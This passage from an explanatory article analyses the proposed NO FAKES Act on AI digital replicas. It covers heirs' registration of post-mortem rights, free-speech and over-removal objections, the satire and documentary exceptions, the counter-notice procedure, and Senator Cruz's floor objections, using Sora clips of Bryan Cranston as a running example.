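Under the bill, the right passes to a person's heirs and lasts for ten years after death. The heirs can then renew it for five years at a time if they show authorized public use of the person's voice or likeness in the preceding two years. The right ends no later than 70 years after death. The bill would apply to people who died before Congress passed it, but for King the first ten years ran out in 1978.

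Under the version introduced in May 2026, that would apparently have left King's estate with nothing, because the deadline for renewing the right had also passed decades earlier. The committee added a provision for people who died at least ten years before enactment, allowing the right holder to register with the Copyright Office up to 90 days after the law took effect, or about nine months after enactment. The estate would have to show authorized public use of King's voice or likeness during the two years before enactment.

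Another committee change makes that proof much easier. If a recording or film in which the person is readily identifiable is commercially available, that alone counts as authorized public use. Recordings of King's speeches would qualify if they were on sale in those two years. The estate could then renew its right every five years, but only until April 2038.

If the estate registered, it could send TikTok a notice just as Cranston could, and it could sue a user who knowingly posted an unauthorized clip. It would not have to show that it had already asked anyone to stop, as it would under OpenAI's opt-out rule. The user could rely on the exception for historical portrayals more easily than in Cranston's case. If the estate missed the deadline, it would have no claim under the bill and would have to rely on whatever state law still protected King.

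The Robin Williams and George Carlin estates would also need to register, since both men died more than ten years ago. The estates should have little trouble showing recent use as long as Williams's films and Carlin's comedy recordings remain on sale. If someone died as long ago but left no recordings on the market, the family would probably have no right to register. Even with a valid registration, Zelda Williams and Kelly Carlin-McCall could enforce the right to their fathers' likenesses only if they had inherited it or its owner authorized them to act.

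## The free-speech and platform objections

The most useful part of the NO FAKES Act for Bryan Cranston or Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate would be the power to make a platform take down a clip by sending a written notice. The bill's critics worry that other people would misuse these notices and that platforms would delete lawful videos rather than defend them.

### Censorship and privacy

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants Congress to reject the bill. Nine days before the Senate committee vote, Trendacosta (2026) wrote for the group in *Tell Congress* that the bill would create "another layer of internet censorship" instead of targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas.

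The sponsors' design of the right gives this some support, since heirs can hold it long after the person has died and has no privacy to protect. The right also covers harmless jokes, not just scams.

The sponsors describe the bill in more personal terms. Senator Chris Coons told the committee it was about "what's most personal to us", Roll Call reported. Senator Marsha Blackburn said in a statement from her office that AI should not give "scammers and online predators a free pass".

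Cranston's complaint doesn't fit either side's account very well. The Sora clips were neither an invasion of privacy nor a fraud, so a law limited to those harms would not have given him back control of his face and voice.

### Why platforms might remove too much

Amy Bos, vice president of NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, said the bill creates "a dangerous financial incentive" for platforms to remove lawful material. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has also warned that platforms may remove too much material.

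The bill gives platforms an incentive to delete videos. A platform that deletes a video after a valid notice keeps its safe harbor and loses one video among millions. If it leaves the video up and a court later finds a violation, it owes at least $25,000, even if it has otherwise followed the takedown rules in good faith.

Coons called the bill a "real compromise" that came out of long talks with the people it would affect. Under one concession in the U.S. Senate text, a platform that has registered an agent and reasonably believes a clip is not a digital replica owes only actual damages if it is wrong. This limit does not apply to a platform that knows a clip is a lifelike replica but leaves it up because it thinks the clip is satire.

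TikTok and YouTube, which would receive many of these notices, support the bill. Their support suggests they find the takedown system acceptable, but it doesn't answer Bos's objection, because a wrongful removal mainly harms the user who made the video.

The software industry's criticism came from the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents more than 350 companies and wants a federal right. Speaking for the association before a House Judiciary subcommittee on June 30, Mohr (2026, *Written Testimony*) accepted that replicas were already being used to defraud consumers and exploit performers, and said the question was "how precisely" Congress should act.

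Mohr pointed out that the bill's procedure for restoring a video is part of the safe harbor for "online services", a term that excludes most video-streaming services and, unless they choose to register, app stores and private cloud storage. These companies would still have reason to delete material when someone complained, and its creator would have no procedure under the bill for getting it back. Mohr called this "easy to remove, nearly impossible to restore". The gap would not have affected the Cranston clips much, since the procedure would cover both TikTok and a feed like Sora's.

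He also objected that the bill leaves older state laws in force, so companies would face a federal standard as well as Tennessee's ELVIS Act and other state laws. Bos made the same complaint. Blackburn has said that America needs "one set of rules for AI" and called NO FAKES a critical part of it. Her bill's exceptions for state laws fit poorly with that goal, but they are valuable to Cranston because the broader federal override Mohr wants could take away his California claims against OpenAI.

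### The exceptions for news, documentary and satire

FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that the bill puts satire and documentaries at risk. The sponsors' answer is a list of uses that do not violate the right:

- **News, public affairs and sports.** The replica must be the subject of the report or materially relevant to it. A television report on the Sora dispute could show the Cranston clips.
- **Documentary, historical and biographical work.** The replica must portray the person as themselves, and some fictionalization is allowed. The exception fails if the replica creates a false impression that the recording is authentic and the person took part. A separate limit applies to replicas in music recordings that accompany a film or video.
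- **Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody.** The use must be "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest".
- **Fleeting or negligible uses.**
- **Advertisements for any of these works,** if the replica is relevant to the work's subject.

None of these exceptions covers sexually explicit replicas.

The documentary exception could fail to protect careful filmmakers. A director might recreate a speech that King gave but nobody recorded. The bill allows some invention in historical films, but a scene realistic enough to pass for archive footage could lose the exception.

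The satire exception has no such condition about false impressions, so a satirical clip would not lose protection just because some viewers believed it. But the bill defines neither "bona fide" nor "consistent with the public interest", so a satirist could not be sure of meeting either test until a judge had ruled. Courts would also have to read the exceptions in light of the First Amendment, which would probably help satirists who could afford to go to court.

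Cartoonists and human impressionists would not need an exception, because their work falls outside the bill's definition of a digital replica.

### Why an "AI-made" label is no defense

Someone who posts an unauthorized replica cannot avoid liability by labeling it as AI-generated or saying that the person depicted did not consent to it. This can look excessive to critics, since a clearly labeled joke deceives nobody.

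The rule follows from the sponsors' aim of letting people decide whether anyone may copy them. A label informs viewers but doesn't give the person being copied a choice. Sora put visible watermarks on its videos at launch. If a label were enough, those watermarks could have defeated Cranston's claim even though he never consented.

A label might still help to prove that an exception applied, though it would not be a defense by itself. A documentary maker, for example, could use a label to show that a reconstruction did not create a false impression of authenticity.

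### How a user could get a video back

The committee's text sets out a counter-notice procedure for users who think a platform has removed their work by mistake. It would run as follows:

1. The platform removes the video after a valid complaint and takes reasonable steps to tell both sides promptly.
2. The user sends a written counter-notice to the platform's registered agent. It must identify the video and where it appeared, and include the user's address, telephone number and email address. The user must sign it by hand in front of a notary. The bill sets no deadline for sending it.
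3. In the same document, the user declares under penalty of perjury that they believe the removal was a mistake. They must assert that the video is not a replica, that its use was authorized, or that an exception or other legal defense applies. A user who relies on an exception must briefly explain why it fits. They must also accept the jurisdiction of a federal court and agree to receive legal papers from the person who complained.
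4. The platform decides whether to restore the video. If it chooses to, it sends the complainant a copy of the counter-notice and waits at least 14 days from the date it received the document.
5. If the complainant sues, the video stays down. Otherwise the platform puts it back, though the bill gives no latest date for doing so.

Mohr compared this with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law behind most copyright takedowns. Under that law, a service that receives a proper counter-notice must restore the material within 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court. Under the NO FAKES Act, the service may choose whether to restore the material and must wait at least 14 days before doing so.

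The formalities also burden the user more than the complainant. A complainant can sign electronically and needs only to state a good-faith belief that the video is unauthorized and that no exception applies. Complainants must make a statement under penalty of perjury only if they are neither the right holder nor another eligible plaintiff, and the statement covers only their authority to act. The user has to swear to the merits and find a notary. If the platform agrees to restore the video, the complainant also receives the user's contact details, which could frighten an anonymous satirist more than the paperwork.

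Making restoration harder than clicking a box has some merit, because an anonymous harasser could otherwise bring back a damaging fake within minutes. The bill also makes anyone who knowingly misrepresents a video in a takedown notice liable for at least $25,000, and it counts failing to consider the exceptions in good faith as a knowing misrepresentation. But the same penalty applies to false counter-notices, so a user with an honest but uncertain case might decide not to contest the removal.

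### The Michael Jackson selfie as a test case

The Sora clip of Michael Jackson with Cranston's Walter White is a joke, but it probably would not count as parody. In copyright cases, American courts usually treat parody as humor that comments on the work or person it imitates, while satire borrows from one source to comment on something else. The clip's humor comes from putting the two together, and it makes no obvious point about Cranston, Jackson or *Breaking Bad*.

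The clip's maker could argue that it satirizes celebrity video blogs. A judge might accept this, since the First Amendment protects silly entertainment as well as serious criticism, but the argument is weak. The clip that puts the *Breaking Bad* cast in the Vietnam War would be similarly hard to defend. The documentary exception would not help either clip, because Cranston appears as a fictional character in an invented scene.

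If Cranston's agency sent a valid notice, TikTok would take the clip down, probably without spending long on whether it was satire. The company could not reasonably claim that such a lifelike clip was not a replica. If it kept the clip online, it would risk $25,000 should a court decide the clip was not satire, and one joke earns TikTok almost nothing. The user could send a counter-notice, but few people would visit a notary and swear an oath to restore a Walter White joke. The clip would stay down without any court deciding whether it was lawful.

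Political satire has a much stronger case in court but faces much the same risk of removal by platforms. A lifelike video of a senator running a lemonade stand that sells votes, for example, comments on a public official's conduct, so the satire exception should cover it. But if the senator's staff sent a notice, TikTok would face the same $25,000 risk, and its lawyers might well choose removal. If the video had been posted ten days before an election, the 14-day wait would keep it down until after the vote, even if the satirist replied that afternoon and TikTok agreed to restore it.

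The staff would risk a penalty for ignoring the satire exception, which might deter some bad takedown notices. But the satirist would have to sue to collect it, and by then the election would be over. The critics are right about this part of the bill. A short deadline for restoring political material would help and would do little harm to someone in Cranston's position.

### Cruz's objections in the Senate

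Several senators raised these concerns before the Judiciary Committee approved the bill in June. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, warned that Congress should not "inadvertently chill free speech" while protecting creators. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, thought the text had improved substantially but wanted obligations better suited to music services, video game developers and platforms of different sizes. Republicans Ted Cruz of Texas and Eric Schmitt of Missouri also had reservations.

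The committee made some concessions. It limited liability where a replica resembles an unknown person purely by coincidence, and it exempted characters that players create or customize in video games from the rules on user uploads. Neither change addressed the notary, the optional restoration or the 14-day wait.

On September 30, 2026, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a recorded vote but fails if one senator objects. Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, says he questioned whether the law could reach satire from *The Onion* or the AI images and videos that President Trump shares. "I am happy to work with you," he told Blackburn, but "at least as of now, I object".

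Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and would target online scams that would be illegal offline. This did not really answer Cruz's point, since a satirical video is not a scam. The satire exception better answers his example of *The Onion*, at least in court. Trump's videos would be harder to classify, because a lifelike fake of a political opponent might be satire or an attempt to mislead, depending on the case.

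Coons answered the charge that the bill was not ready by calling it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is" and listing the hearings, technical work and committee sessions behind it. That was a fair reply, but a long process does not show that the speech provisions work.

Free speech may not have been Cruz's only reason for objecting. According to Raw Story, he and Blackburn had been at odds since a deal to block state AI laws for five years collapsed in 2025. Blackburn wanted to put NO FAKES into a larger package with limits on state AI laws and protections for children online. Over the summer, Cruz told Trump that the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate. But he had already raised speech concerns in June, before he objected on the floor, even though he voted for the bill in committee that month. He objected to unanimous consent again on November 17.

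### The Take It Down Act

On the Senate floor in September, Cruz pointed to his own Take It Down Act as the only major AI-related bill to become law in the current Congress. The act, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish real or AI-generated intimate images without the subject's consent. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

Mohr called the Take It Down Act "the model worth emulating" because Congress had targeted one clear harm and left the makers of general software alone. The Act's narrow scope also limits the speech problem, since few satirists or documentary makers need to publish fake intimate images of real people. The takedown process can still produce mistakes, and the Act has no counter-notice procedure.

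The law would not have helped Cranston. Sora showed him clothed and standing in a parking lot, and the law does not cover ordinary scenes, even when the person shown never agreed to appear. It may also miss some of the fetish videos that Public Citizen complained about. The NO FAKES Act would cover those videos if they were realistic enough to identify someone.

Another narrow bill would leave Cranston in the same position. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed on January 13, 2026, would let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* lists damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the images are connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. As under NO FAKES, labeling an image as fake would not be a defense. The House has not voted on the bill.

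### What happens in January 2027

As of December 5, 2026, neither chamber had passed the NO FAKES Act. The Senate bill was on the calendar and eligible for a vote, but Cruz's objections had blocked the quickest route to passage. Senate leaders could still set aside time for debate and a recorded vote, or Congress could add the text to a larger bill before the end of the year.

If neither happens, the bill and its House companion, which Manatt lists as H.R. 8915, expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The committee's approval would not carry over, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill and start the committee process again.
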